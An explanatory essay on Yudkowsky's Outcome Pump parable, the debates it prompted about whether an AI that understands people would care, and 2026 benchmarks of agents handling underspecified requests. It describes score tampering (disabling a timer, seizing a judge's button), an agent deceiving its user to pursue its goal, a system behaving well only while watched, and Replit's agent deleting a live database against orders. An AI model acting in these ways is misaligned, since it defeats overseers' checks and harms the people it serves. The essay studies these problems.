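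Another proposal requires more than a yes from the son. Within a year, a person with his DNA and a body continuous with his must write on paper that the outcome is good enough and that he values it at some number of dollars. One quick reply was that the genie would take over his body. The dollar figure also makes this test less safe than a plain yes, because it brings back the open-ended score. Suppose the pump weights futures in proportion to the figure he writes. If the son has a one-in-10,000 chance of absent-mindedly adding six zeros, futures with the extra zeros become 100 times as likely as futures without them.

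Approval also has to come from an unaltered mind, which is hard to specify. One reader wanted the genie to choose a path on which the user says thank you "without coercion." Nick Tarleton answered that defining coercion is itself an exhaustive task. He thought a rule against touching the user's brain except through his senses would be a good start, but it would still allow very powerful arguments that he doesn't really want his mother to live. Asked whether he meant arguments that persuade by giving good reasons, in which case a surprising conclusion might be welcome, Tarleton said he meant arguments that work regardless of reasons. He didn't know whether any exist but thought it prudent to assume they do.

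The pump can't argue with anyone, so the son would wrongly approve an outcome only through a rare accident to his brain. A system that plans can look for ways to change the judge's mind, so the probability of wrongful approval no longer depends on luck.

### Systems that act on their own score

Yudkowsky made this point in a later exchange under the essay with the AI researcher Matthew Barnett. Barnett had proposed that a function that rates outcomes well could be connected directly to an AI as its goal. Yudkowsky replied that such a function has to exist physically somewhere. If it is a person pressing a button, an AI that experiments to learn what controls the button will discover that it can drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett thought supervisors could stay in control, because checking work is usually easier than producing it and they can check it using tools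 that have no goals of their own.

AI systems already exploit their scores in milder ways. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe OpenAI's boat-racing agent from 2016, which earned points for hitting targets along the course and learned to keep circling the same targets without finishing the race. It exploited a badly chosen measure but did not tamper with the scoring itself.

An agent could also interfere with the scoring. Suppose its task is to make some code run faster, and another program scores it by timing the code. If the agent can access that program, it can disable the timer and score well without speeding up the code.

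A supervisor who read the agent's changes might well catch this, and that is the kind of checking Barnett has in mind. The son can't check this way, because the pump has already accepted the result by the time he can examine how the password came to be entered.

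## Does the example assume an optimiser that does not understand what you mean?

Yudkowsky designed the pump not to understand what anybody means, so it has no model of the son's intentions. Readers disagree about what its behaviour implies for a wish-granter that does have such a model, and they have drawn three different claims from the story.

| Claim | Its place in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* |
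|---|---|
| A selector with no mind delivers only what its criterion covers, so the criterion has to cover everything the user cares about | Yudkowsky states it outright |
| An intelligent machine would fail to grasp what its user meant | He doesn't state it, though the plot can leave that impression |
| An intelligent machine would grasp what its user meant and pursue something else anyway | He suggests it but doesn't argue for it |

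Yudkowsky mentions genies with minds only briefly. His opening list separates the genies for which no wish is safe from "genies that aren't very powerful or intelligent", which implies that some of the unsafe ones are powerful and intelligent. Later he imagines giving the wish for distance to better and better granters, and he expects "something that neither you nor I would think of" at "higher levels of genie intelligence". Intelligence makes the rescue more dangerous because a cleverer genie has more plans to choose from. Nothing in the passage suggests that the genie has misunderstood the son.

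Yudkowsky's remedy also suggests that misunderstanding isn't the problem. He writes that a safe genie "must share the same values" as the wisher, whereas a misunderstanding would only require a genie that understood the son better. He also remarks that telling such a genie to do what you should wish for "simply runs the genie's should function." Presumably, a genie with other values would follow those values if given the same instruction. This is the closest the essay comes to describing a genie that understands and doesn't care, and Yudkowsky gives no reason to expect one.

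A reader could still easily think the example is about misunderstanding, since the only wish-granter in the story can't process English. Muehlhauser's 2012 retelling added to that impression.

### Jiro's objection

In a 2013 comment on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a reader called Jiro suggested asking the genie how it planned to grant the wish. You would tell it to try again if it described the building exploding, and ask about your mother if it didn't mention what would happen to her. Jiro thought a clueless genie would have no reason to hide anything, so a genie whose description was inadequate in exactly the way needed to fool you would be a malicious one pretending to be clueless.

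Another commenter replied that people have almost no intuition about miracles, so their checks would catch the obvious harms and miss the delayed ones. Jiro thought most miracles would be easy enough to judge. He might not know how a genie could throw his mother out of a building at 100 miles an hour, but he would know that he didn't want it to. He also argued that ordinary rescues can cause delayed harms too, since a door opened by a fireman might let an assassin's bullet through ten years later, just as one opened by a genie might.

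A third commenter, MugaSofer, objected that a superintelligence could use strategies that its owner can't understand. Jiro then asked what to call three kinds of genie. One never knowingly displeases its owner but may do so out of ignorance, another grants wishes in ways that it knows the owner will hate, and the last tries to displease its owner. MugaSofer answered that the ignorant genie hardly needed a name, because genies in these discussions stand for superintelligences, and a superintelligence wouldn't be "too dumb to model you well".

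Jiro thought this ruined the comparison with AI. If a superintelligence has to know what people mean, then when someone tells it to make paperclips, it knows he doesn't want anybody killed for them. He can therefore tell it to make paperclips in the way he means. That instruction wouldn't work with a clueless genie, which is why it makes sense for the genie to blow up the building, but Jiro saw no reason why it wouldn't work with an AI.

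The replies were mostly about what it means to tell a machine something. One commenter called "Do what I mean" mere word-noises, which affect a computer only if somebody has already programmed it to respond to them. The computer could faithfully execute a procedure named `doWhatYouMean()` that doesn't do what you mean. Someone else noted that a spoken order is a pattern of pressure changes in the air, so only megaphones and tape recorders literally do what you tell them.

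### Bensinger's answer

Rob Bensinger, who worked for MIRI for many years, cited Jiro's comment as an example of a common argument and answered it in a post called *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013). He thought Jiro had overlooked the possibility described in the title.

Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would know what people mean, but asked how that knowledge would come to control what it does. Programmers have to write the first version of the system, including its goal, before it is clever enough to understand them. Telling it to do what they mean doesn't help at that stage, because it can't yet understand that instruction either. By the time it can, it already has a goal, and it will use that goal to judge any proposal to change the goal. An AI with the goal of making paperclips could work out exactly what its makers ought to have written, and then use that knowledge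 to make more paperclips.

The instruction to follow a speaker's meaning works only on a system already built to pursue that meaning. Bensinger argued that whoever built such a system would have solved the problem Jiro hoped to avoid. He didn't say that nobody could build one.

This is a good answer to the inference that a machine will do what we mean because it knows what we mean. But it doesn't show that developers will fail, and it assumes that people set the goal before the machine understands what they mean.

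A commenter named Kawoomba had proposed reversing that order. The AI's first goal would be to build accurate models of everything it encountered without affecting any of it. After a set time, it would ask for a new goal, and its makers would tell it to adopt whichever goal they would most want it to have. By then it would understand them well enough to know which goal that was.

The main objection was to the word "affecting". Talking to people or helping them in any way changes them, so somebody would first have to define which changes are allowed. Other commenters suggested that the AI might destroy itself as the surest way to leave the world alone, or kill everyone immediately because one large disturbance now would prevent it from causing even larger ones later.

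Another reader thought they were all making the problem harder than it was by starting with a complete agent and then trying to stop it from acting. A component that models the world doesn't choose actions, so engineers can build and use it without giving it any goals about the world. Developers of language models later worked in roughly this order, training networks first to predict text and then to follow instructions.

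### Loosemore's nanny

In 2012, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore argued that a machine unable to tell human pleasure from a dopamine drip would not be intelligent enough to be dangerous. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), he considered a machine that does know the difference, and denied that a superintelligent machine could know what people mean and not care in the way these stories require.

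The nanny is an AI whose programmers tell it to make people happy. It decides to put everybody on a drip, by force if necessary. According to the story, it is far more intelligent than its makers, so it must know that people are begging it to stop. It must also know that happiness is a loose idea that depends heavily on context, and that its fallible programmers may have encoded the idea badly.

Loosemore argued that an intelligent system would treat such a clash with everything else it knew as a sign that its reasoning had gone wrong. An engineer who calculates that a bridge weighs less than nothing looks for the mistake. The nanny instead has to accept its own conclusion whatever the evidence against it, which Loosemore called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He saw no reason why a nanny that reasoned this way about happiness wouldn't do the same about chemistry or electricity, in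 which case it would never have become clever enough to threaten anyone. He thought a real system with such a flaw would probably notice and repair it.

Loosemore also thought people could avoid the flaw by building a different kind of machine. The nanny deduces its actions from a single goal statement, so one bad definition ruins all of them. He preferred systems in which a very large number of weak constraints bear on each decision, so that one faulty constraint would have very little effect.

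His case is strong if the goal is a concept that the machine has learned. The nanny's idea of happiness would then come from the same experience that taught it that people hate being drugged by force, so the drip would conflict with that idea. But the case is much weaker if the goal is a score. Suppose the nanny's programmers have it maximise the concentration of dopamine in human brains. It knows that people hate the drip and that the programmers wanted something else, but neither fact lowers the concentration, so there is no error for it to find. Similarly, people know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, yet they use contraception without feeling that they have reasoned badly.

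The son's future function is a score, so Loosemore's argument doesn't apply to the pump. Whether it applies to an AI depends on how people build the AI, and neither Loosemore nor Bensinger could settle that with a thought experiment.

### Beliefs and preferences

In February 2024 a reader wrote that the essay hadn't aged well, since language models now carried out ordinary requests as people intended. Yudkowsky replied that the reader had misunderstood both the essay and the larger argument it belonged to. He thought it incredibly unlikely that he would have argued in 2007, or even in 1997, that superintelligences would misunderstand people out of ignorance. He said superintelligences "were always going to know everything relevant" about human desires, and that his larger argument was about whether it is easy to make them care.

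He located the difference roughly where the philosopher David Hume put the gap between "is" and "ought". On one side are a system's beliefs, which say how likely each outcome is. On the other are its preferences, which say how good each outcome is. Decision theory keeps the two apart. An agent with beliefs $P$ and preferences $U$ picks the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

where the sum covers every possible outcome $o$. Learning more about the world changes $P$. It doesn't change $U$.

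Suppose an intelligent agent takes over the rescue and has two options. If it calls the fire brigade, there is a 0.9 chance that the mother ends up 30 metres away. If it ignites the gas, there is a 0.95 chance that she ends up 100 metres away, dead. Otherwise she stays where she is. The agent also knows that the son would be horrified by the explosion. (All the figures are invented.)

| What the agent prefers | Value of calling the fire brigade | Value of igniting the gas | Choice |
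|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in metres | 27 | 95 | Gas |
| An outcome the son would endorse (1 if so, 0 if not) | 0.9 | 0 | Fire brigade |

The agent has the same beliefs in both rows. In the first, it fully understands the son but still blows up his mother, because the ranking doesn't account for what he would think of that.

The pump has no beliefs. The world supplies the base distribution and the future function supplies the preferences, so the son can put his values only in the future function. Yudkowsky says this is partly why he chose a pump. An essay about ignorance would have shown an AI that kept mispredicting people and being surprised. He adds that if anyone had asked him in 2007 whether a superintelligence could predict what people would want done about the woman in the building, he would have answered "OBVIOUSLY yes".

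The agent's knowledge of the son does affect its behaviour in one way, which the pump can't illustrate. Suppose the agent has to announce its plan, and the son would stop the explosion nine times out of ten. The expected distance from igniting the gas is then only 9.5 metres, so the agent calls the fire brigade. If it can keep quiet, the expected distance is 95 metres again. An agent that wants distance and understands the son therefore has a reason to deceive him that a clueless genie lacks.

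This is a problem for Jiro's idea of questioning the genie, which works only if the genie has to answer truthfully. The agent bears the son no ill will, though Jiro would have called it malicious because it knowingly does what the son would hate. Its goal is distance, and the son's objections interfere with that goal. The pump, which has no knowledge, produced a similar result when the beam fell on the son before he could press the Regret Button.

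In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a preface to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He complains that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that he or MIRI had expected superintelligences to have great difficulty understanding or predicting human values. He says the example isn't literally about an AI, and that he would have used an AI if the essay had been about what AIs can't do. The essay's point is the algorithmic complexity of human values, which matters because of what a superintelligence would have to want. Matthew Barnett, who had published a critique of MIRI the year before, thought the preface might be aimed at him and replied that he had never accused MIRI of expecting this.

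In 2001 Yudkowsky mocked films about AIs that misinterpret their orders, which supports his account of what he believed. But the preface is less convincing about what readers could learn from the essay.

### Is the story about AI?

Martin Randall, a LessWrong user, replied that the story is plainly a parable about AI. He sympathised with the complaint that people had misinterpreted it, since parables provoke thought but are a poor way to communicate clearly.

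Randall draws his evidence from the essay and from Yudkowsky's other writing at the time. *Lost Purposes*, which Yudkowsky published the day after the essay and which links to it, describes people going astray when they make wishes, sometimes with many patches, to an imagined AI genie. The essay also makes claims about intelligent genies, which would be odd if it concerned only the complexity of values. Yudkowsky puts the pump in the class of genies for which no wish is safe, and Randall points out that the only member of that class Yudkowsky expected to meet in reality was an AI.

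Randall adds that the time-travel pump is easy to use safely, so the statement that no wish is safe makes sense only as part of a parable. The pump's arithmetic supports his claim about safety only when an ordinary rescue is already reasonably likely.

Randall also cites Yudkowsky's 2007 reply to Eric, in which one pump could "unfortunately" wish a stronger one into existence. Yudkowsky went on to predict an explosion of optimisation power that trial and error couldn't control. He added that this happened to natural selection when it developed humans.

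The Outcome Pump is Yudkowsky's argument about self-improving AI with the word "pump" in place of "AI". Eric, an early reader, worked this out after clicking on Yudkowsky's name and finding the Singularity Institute's website, and said he now understood the "unfortunately". Another early reader assumed that the lessons about genies were meant for artificial intelligences.

Yudkowsky's reply to Randall was milder than his preface. He agreed that the story "certainly bears upon AI", but said it does so by making a point about how complex a task is. The story used an unintelligent mechanism to discuss the task itself, regardless of which machine performs it.

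The two men disagree less than this exchange suggests. Randall doesn't think the story predicts a stupid AI. He compares anyone who reads it that way to someone who hears that the Kingdom of Heaven is like a pearl and looks for it inside oysters. The 2007 comments leave little doubt that Yudkowsky was thinking about AI when he wrote the essay, but they don't show that he expected an AI to misunderstand anyone. If anything, a genie that outgrows its owner's control seems to understand him rather well.

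Randall is wrong, though, to doubt that people make this misreading, which he called farcical. Jiro made something very like it in 2013, when he took the exploding building to be the work of a clueless genie and concluded that the example had no bearing on AI.

### Can complexity be separated from learning?

Yudkowsky's defence depends on distinguishing how much information has to get into a system's preferences from how hard it is for the system to learn that information. He says the essay is about the first question and doesn't address the second. Another commenter on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* argued that he can't separate the two, because algorithmic complexity is itself a measure of how hard something is to learn to predict.

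A textbook result in learning theory shows what the commenter had in mind. Suppose a learner considers every rule that takes $n$ bits to write down. One of them is correct, and the learner picks any rule that fits $m$ random examples. It can be at least $1-\delta$ sure that its rule is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new cases if

$$m\ge\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(n\ln 2+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

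About 694,000 examples are enough for a rule of 10,000 bits, with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 1%. Doubling the number of bits roughly doubles the number of examples. The formula is the same whether the rule predicts the son's verdicts or ranks futures for a machine to choose from, so the commenter is right that complexity alone doesn't distinguish a belief from a preference.

How a system uses the rule still matters. The 1% error rate applies to new cases of the same kind as the examples. If a system only uses the rule to predict what the son will say about ordinary fires, it will be wrong about one time in 100. If it searches all possible futures for the one that the rule ranks highest, it may well pick one that the rule gets wrong. So a rule that is accurate enough to serve as a belief may be too inaccurate to serve as a preference, even though it has the same number of bits in both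 cases.

The commenter doubted that there is much of a boundary between predicting and acting, since a program that predicts text needs only a way to turn its text into actions. The commenter also objected that complexity depends on a prior, and that the essay seemed to use the prior of an evil genie who speaks English. The commenter argued that nobody expects a real AI to resemble such a genie, and that Yudkowsky never defends the choice.

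Two other readers of the essay tried to work out what complexity adds to the larger argument. The first argued that an AI gets its values from some process that people don't know how to steer towards a particular target, and that without steering, this process will tend to favour simple values over complex ones. Because human values are complex, this reader concluded, the AI is unlikely to end up with them.

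The second reader replied that the conclusion follows even without the claim that values are complex. If a set of values takes $n$ bits to specify, a process that nobody can steer has to hit the right one of $2^n$ strings by luck. With only 30 bits, the chance is about one in a billion. On this view, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the inability to steer, and hitting simple values by luck would be almost as hopeless as hitting complex ones.

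The first reader agreed that steering is the problem but thought that complexity would matter if people had partial control. For example, they might be able to make an AI more or less ambitious but control nothing else about it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that developers can reliably set 40 bits of an AI's preferences. They can then give it any goal that takes 30 bits, but not one that takes 10,000. Yudkowsky's point about complexity is therefore important if developers have some control but not enough, and much less so if they have none or can transfer any number of bits.

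### From the pump to a machine that understands

Part of the story applies to any optimiser, however intelligent. An optimiser's choices depend on how it ranks its options, so its knowledge of what people want can protect them only if that knowledge affects the ranking in the right way. Jiro's mistake was to assume that a machine that knew what people wanted would also rank its options accordingly, or would start to when someone asked.

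The son has to put all his values into the future function because the pump has nowhere else to store them. An agent with a good model of the son could have a much shorter goal, such as bringing about an outcome he would endorse, and use the model to fill in the details. The information in the model would still have to determine how the agent ranks outcomes, but nobody would have to write it down. Barnett thinks systems like GPT-4 have brought this considerably closer.

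Anyone who uses the pump to argue that an AI could understand people and still be dangerous therefore needs the further premise that developers won't be able to make the AI pursue what they mean, even though it knows what they mean. Bensinger supported this premise by arguing that the goal comes before the understanding. Loosemore argued against it, saying that the goal and the understanding would be made of the same concepts in a well-designed mind. Yudkowsky believes the premise and has defended it elsewhere, but the thought experiment can't provide evidence for it.

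The argument also assumes that an AI has something as definite as a future function. The formula separates beliefs from preferences because decision theorists wrote it that way, but a trained network may have no such division. It might instead have a tangle of habits, with its understanding of people directly shaping much of what it does, and no single quantity that it tries to maximise. That could make it safer than the pump, as Loosemore hoped, or just harder to predict.

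Even if the premise is true, an intelligent machine probably wouldn't fail the way the pump does. The commenter who objected to Yudkowsky's use of complexity considered a system that behaves well in training because it is waiting for an opportunity to pursue some other aim. Such a system wouldn't grant wishes in perverse ways. It would save the son's mother exactly as he wanted while he had power over it, and wouldn't save her at all once he had lost that power. Watching it rescue people while he still had power wouldn't help him tell it from a safe genie, because both would send for a fireman.

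## What have language models shown about unstated constraints?

If the son now gave a chatbot the wish he shouted, "Get my mother out of the building!", it would almost certainly tell him to call the fire brigade, and he wouldn't need to add that he wants her alive. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2024 that language models can answer at least some questions about what people would want in a story like his. People who know the essay well still disagree about whether this undermines the larger argument that the pump supports.

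### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett thought the evidence from language models should have changed minds at MIRI. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), he argues that MIRI's researchers had long expected difficulty with what they called value identification, the problem of obtaining a usable function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones as people would. In a 2016 paper, Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares described the Disney version of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse's broom floods the room because its objective leaves out other things Mickey cares about. He called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. He also treated choosing an objective and getting a machine to pursue it as separate tasks, and Barnett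 concluded that MIRI had expected both to be difficult.

Barnett then turned to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, and it generally did what he intended rather than what he literally typed. He judged that it could tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as well as an average person.

Barnett's argument required an AI to report its judgments honestly as well as understand people. An AI that understood people perfectly might still lie about an outcome or refuse to comment, and its developers couldn't then use that understanding. GPT-4 gives its judgment when asked. Barnett expected that developers would soon be able to show a model an outcome, ask whether it was good, and use the answers as the kind of function MIRI had wanted.

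He concluded that this part of the problem was easier than MIRI had portrayed it. He did not conclude that GPT-4 cares about people, or that MIRI had expected AIs to misunderstand people. He thought the complexity of human values shows only that an AI has to learn them, since nobody can write them out by hand.

Barnett suspects that MIRI expected machines to master language only shortly before they matched people at everything else, too late for their makers to use the skill. Bensinger has said that he and Yudkowsky did not expect GPT-4's command of language to come so early. In Bensinger's own argument about the genie that knows but doesn't care, programmers have to finalize the machine's goal before the machine can understand it. GPT-4 weakens that argument because much of its understanding came while people could still retrain it.

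MIRI could reply that it always needed something better than a human-level judge. Barnett finds that standard unreasonable and quotes *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* against it. In that essay, Yudkowsky writes about describing "all the judgments you would make", which an ordinary brain already contains. Barnett's reading seems fair, because the son wants his mother safe by his own standards and isn't asking for a perfect theory of ethics.

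A bigger gap in the argument is that chatting with GPT-4 doesn't test whether a machine can safely optimise the function, which Barnett's own definition requires. It only tests GPT-4's judgement of outcomes that somebody thought to ask about, and a powerful search might rank stranger ones first. One commenter agreed that language models capture fuzzy concepts well, but wouldn't use any current model to rate outcomes, because people can trick them and they make things up.

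Barnett later endorsed a comparison by a reader called Linch. Suppose someone in 2000 had learned that a 100-line Python program specified human values perfectly. People could have stopped worrying about how to write the specification, but alignment would not have been solved, because an AI trained on the program's verdicts might have ended up pursuing something else that happened to score well. Linch thought that by 2023 a rougher version of that program existed in part of GPT-4's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and was about as good as a person at the 85th percentile. Barnett added that he cared less about whether human values are simple than about having a cheap, explicit representation of them that developers can use as feedback in training.

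### Having the function and using it

Barnett restated his case in the comments under *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in October 2024. He took Yudkowsky's larger argument to be that human value is complex and therefore hard to get an AI to care about. He argued that if developers have a function that rates outcomes reliably, they only need an AI that cares about the function's output, which is much simpler to specify than everything people value.

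Yudkowsky replied that his essay is about how much has to get into the AI, and that even a perfect black box for judging outcomes wouldn't reduce that. He said such a box might simplify some approaches to alignment, but he thought they would still fail because developers don't know how to make an AI aim at a target of their choice. He also warned that an AI could tamper with whatever physical thing did the judging.

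Barnett answered that he was making a narrow point about what people now call outer alignment, which other remaining difficulties didn't refute. Yudkowsky rejected the label, which someone else had invented years after he wrote the essay. He said the essay shows only that "crisp physical predicates", such as distance from a building, won't capture what you want. Barnett had never denied that, but he objected to the role the parable had played in arguments that alignment is hard.

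A comparison from the same thread illustrates Yudkowsky's side. Alice wants to grow meat in vats from cow cells, and she estimates that the cells need about 500 particular gene variants. Bob tells her that researchers have published a program that scores any genome for this purpose. She can now describe her target in one line of code, but she still has no way to put the 500 variants into a cell. Another reader thought the comparison fit 2007 better than the present, since researchers now have several plans for using what an AI has learned about human values to direct what it does.

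I think the second reader is right that Alice now has some tools. Developers already use one model's judgments to train another, and this visibly changes how the second model behaves. But a trained model that behaves well could be pursuing either what people value or something else that earned the same scores, and the owner of Barnett's function can't use it to tell which.

The thread also distinguished two arguments that complex values make alignment difficult. The argument about steering is that a process nobody can direct is unlikely to give an AI complex values. The argument about pointing is that complex values are harder to point to than simple ones, so making an AI pursue them takes more work. Barnett's evidence counts against the argument about pointing, because a short reference to a learned function may be enough to point to complex values, but the evidence doesn't affect the argument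 about steering.

The reader who thought that the argument about steering didn't need complexity also doubted its premises, arguing that people have little trouble getting machines to compute very complex functions, including specifications of human value that would have seemed like "impossible magic back in 2007". The remaining difficulty, if there is one, is in this reader's view getting such a function to serve as the AI's own values.

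### Wentworth's answer

In January 2025, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, wrote that, in short, language models had not solved the problem of hidden complexity.

Wentworth first considered language models' ability to answer questions about what people want. He argued that if this were enough, asking an ordinary human would already have solved the problem. He thinks people understand their own wishes too poorly for their answers to be safe to optimise. This challenges Barnett's standard of human-level judgement.

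Wentworth gave more weight to how language models solve problems. A model trained on human writing tends to suggest the kind of thing a person would do, and what people do about fires satisfies most of the unstated constraints. The pump would have been fairly safe for the same reason if its base distribution had consisted of ordinary rescues. So he accepted that a model used in this way does handle hidden complexity.

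But he thought the protection lasts only as long as people keep using models in exactly this way. Developers might scale up the methods behind o1, a model OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, or build large systems in which many copies of a model divide up the work. Each new method could lose some of the human habits, so somebody would have to check each one separately.

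His example is an imitation of a very large organisation, made out of language models. One department has to put out a fire. Every model in it may understand that people don't want their grandmothers crushed, but nobody has told the department that grandma is in the house. It finds an efficient method, which is to collapse the house and smother the flames.

Dividing up the work makes this kind of failure more likely. As a made-up example, suppose 20 teams work on the fire and each has an independent 95% chance of hearing about grandma. There is then a 64% chance that at least one team hasn't heard. Fire brigades deal with the same problem by searching buildings and asking neighbours who is inside.

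Wentworth also argued that people can't avoid the risk forever by sticking to human-like solutions, because much of AI's value lies in solving problems that are too hard for humans. Developers have since moved a long way in the direction he warned about, and language models now work as agents that use tools to carry out long tasks by themselves. Several research groups have tested what these agents do when a request leaves something out.

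### Do agents work out what people left unsaid?

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 real conversations between programmers and coding agents. In 56 of them, the first instruction omitted requirements that later turned out to be necessary. The programmers supplied many of these in later messages, and an agent could have worked out 52% of the useful additions from the project itself. Their situation is much more forgiving than the son's, since a programmer can usually add a forgotten requirement by sending another message.

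Liu and colleagues then built 64 tasks whose instructions leave out something important. In one of them, payments at an online checkout keep timing out, and the user asks the agent to add a module that retries them. The request logs show that the shop has usually charged the customer already and only the confirmation got lost, so the requested module would charge people twice.

Every task has five requirements. The user's opening request covers at most two of them, and in 39% of the tasks it covers none. Human reviewers checked that an agent could infer each missing requirement from the files, the records or its own experiments. The agent may submit its work up to four times, and after a failure a simulated user complains about a visible consequence, such as a double charge.

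Eight leading models succeeded 53 to 67 percentage points less often with these requests than with complete specifications, and four attempts with feedback did not close the gap. The researchers also tried telling the models to treat the request as complete and infer nothing, which makes them behave rather like the pump. Telling them to treat the request as evidence instead raised their scores by 16 to 34 points. So the models can infer a good deal of what people leave out, but far from all of it.

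Unlike the son, who knows that he wants his mother alive and fails to say so, the shopkeeper doesn't know that the first payment went through. Still, the shopkeeper would object to charging customers twice, and any competent model would know that. The agent fails because it doesn't discover that its work will charge them twice. Liu and colleagues found that most failures were of this type. Agents never opened the record that mattered, ignored evidence in their own test output, or fixed the one case the user had complained about and missed the rule behind it.

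In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) found something similar on a simulated iPhone. They gave 16 models 205 simple requests with hidden complications. For example, a user who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space presumably doesn't want to lose current projects or files with no backup. Someone who forwards an email thread to a new supplier doesn't want the supplier to read internal comments about prices. The agent could look for such complications but couldn't ask the user anything.

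The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every criterion in 48.3% of the scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 did best in the 56 scenarios that involved severe and irreversible harm, meeting every criterion in 50% of them. The scoring is strict, because one missed criterion fails the whole scenario, and GPT-5.2-pro met about 73% of the individual criteria on average. But strict scoring is probably right for a rescue, where the mother can still die if three out of four conditions are met.

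We can infer little from these rates about how often agents fail in ordinary use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter made the scenarios harder until a leading model failed and discarded every scenario that all the models passed. They also tested models that developers have since replaced. Their analysis of 156 partial failures is more informative, since the agent could have found what it needed in every case. Agents often acted without looking around first, left related settings unchanged, or altered something without checking whether the change should be temporary.

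The largest of these studies, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), used seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version was complete, and each of the others made either the goal, the background information or the rules ambiguous or missing. The study tested five models in four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work. Three attempts at each combination made 20,160 runs in total.

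| What was wrong with the instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Background information missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Rules ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents usually failed to finish when the goal was missing, so the user would notice that something was wrong. When the rules were missing instead, they finished as often as before but broke the rules almost every time. The son's wish is of this second, more dangerous kind, because the pump gets his mother out of the building and the omission shows only in how it does so.

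The bottom row overstates the failure, though, because Huang and colleagues scored agents on rules nobody had told them, including some that were not common sense. In a scheduling task, the complete instructions prohibit access to certain profiles, but a human assistant who had never heard of the prohibition might well open them too. The row with ambiguous rules is fairer because the agents had at least a hint that a limit existed. They still broke the rules in more than half of those runs.

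In the top row, agents that knew the rules followed them 98.7% of the time, so in these tasks they broke rules mostly because they didn't know them. These agents would probably have kept to the son's list of constraints if someone had given it to them.

### Do they ask?

Unlike the pump, people and agents can ask when they aren't sure what someone wants, but agents seldom asked about rules. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every question had received a full answer, the share of successful runs would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% where the goal was missing. Where the rules were missing, compliance would have risen only from 4.7% to 9.4%, which implies that agents asked anything in fewer than about one in ten of those runs.

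This makes sense if agents ask when they get stuck. An agent can't proceed without a goal, but it can keep working when it hasn't been told about a rule. To ask about the rule, it would have to suspect that one exists, and nothing in the task forces it to.

The harness also affected how often agents asked questions. In one of the four harnesses, agents asked in 26.6% of the runs with faulty instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. Developers can therefore make agents ask more often without training a new model, although a user who has to answer too many questions may stop reading them. *π-Bench* (2026), a test of personal assistants, takes account of this by recording whether an assistant inferred each hidden requirement or needed the user to provide it.

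Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules for how their models should handle requests like these. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should look for the most plausible reading of a request, interpreting it neither too literally nor too liberally. The constitution distinguishes what a person asks for from the goal behind the request, and from "background desiderata", the standards an answer should meet that nobody would think to mention. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but it needn't fix them. It also shouldn't rewrite the program in another language.

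OpenAI's Model Spec similarly tells its models to consider the intention and context behind an instruction as well as its wording. They should weigh the harm of a wrong guess against the nuisance of a question, and minimize side effects, especially irreversible ones. The constitution also calls for special caution before destructive actions, when pausing to check with a human is most likely to be worth the delay.

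Both documents rely on what the model has already learned about people rather than trying to list the unstated constraints. The son relied on a passer-by's common sense in the same way when he shouted for help. The documents' instructions would not help the pump, and they help an agent only if it acts on what it infers.

### Knowing the constraint and breaking it

In an early example, a model broke a constraint that the user had stated. In early 2024 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen reported that he had asked ChatGPT to "write a non-rhyming poem" every week for about a year, and that it had rhymed every time until the latest update. It could explain what rhyme is and correctly identify the rhyming words in its own poem, but then it would rhyme again.

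One reader thought the model wasn't clever enough. In response, Gwern gave the same request for an unrhymed poem about pizza to ChatGPT and to davinci-002, a much weaker model that he believed OpenAI had not tuned on human feedback. The weaker model wrote a bad poem without rhymes, and ChatGPT rhymed. This compares only one poem from each, though he had seen the same failure from ChatGPT hundreds of times. He blamed the tuning, and first guessed that it had taught ChatGPT to stay with safe, familiar verse because the model handled the sounds of words poorly. Later he also considered it plausible that the people rating its answers had marked down poems that didn't rhyme. Under either explanation, ChatGPT interpreted the request correctly, but its training had favoured rhyme.

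The problem has since faded. In *‘The Fourth Truth Of Pain’ Graveyard*, Gwern dates the return of decent machine poetry to late 2024 and 2025, and mainly credits models that reason before they answer and better methods of training on feedback. But some of the habit remains. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) collected 1.1 million poems from 16 models. They found that each model could produce thousands of different rhyming pairs, but the most common 1% of pairs made up 31% to 50% of the rhymes, compared with about 12% in a much smaller collection of published human poems. They didn't test whether the models would stop rhyming on request.

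Agents have also broken explicit instructions with more serious results than an unwanted rhyme. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes. Lemkin had already stated the relevant constraint, so he didn't need a longer wish. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, which protects the live data whatever the agent does.

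In a more serious case, an agent might attack a stranger's computer during a task, even though it would say that such an attack was harmful if asked separately.

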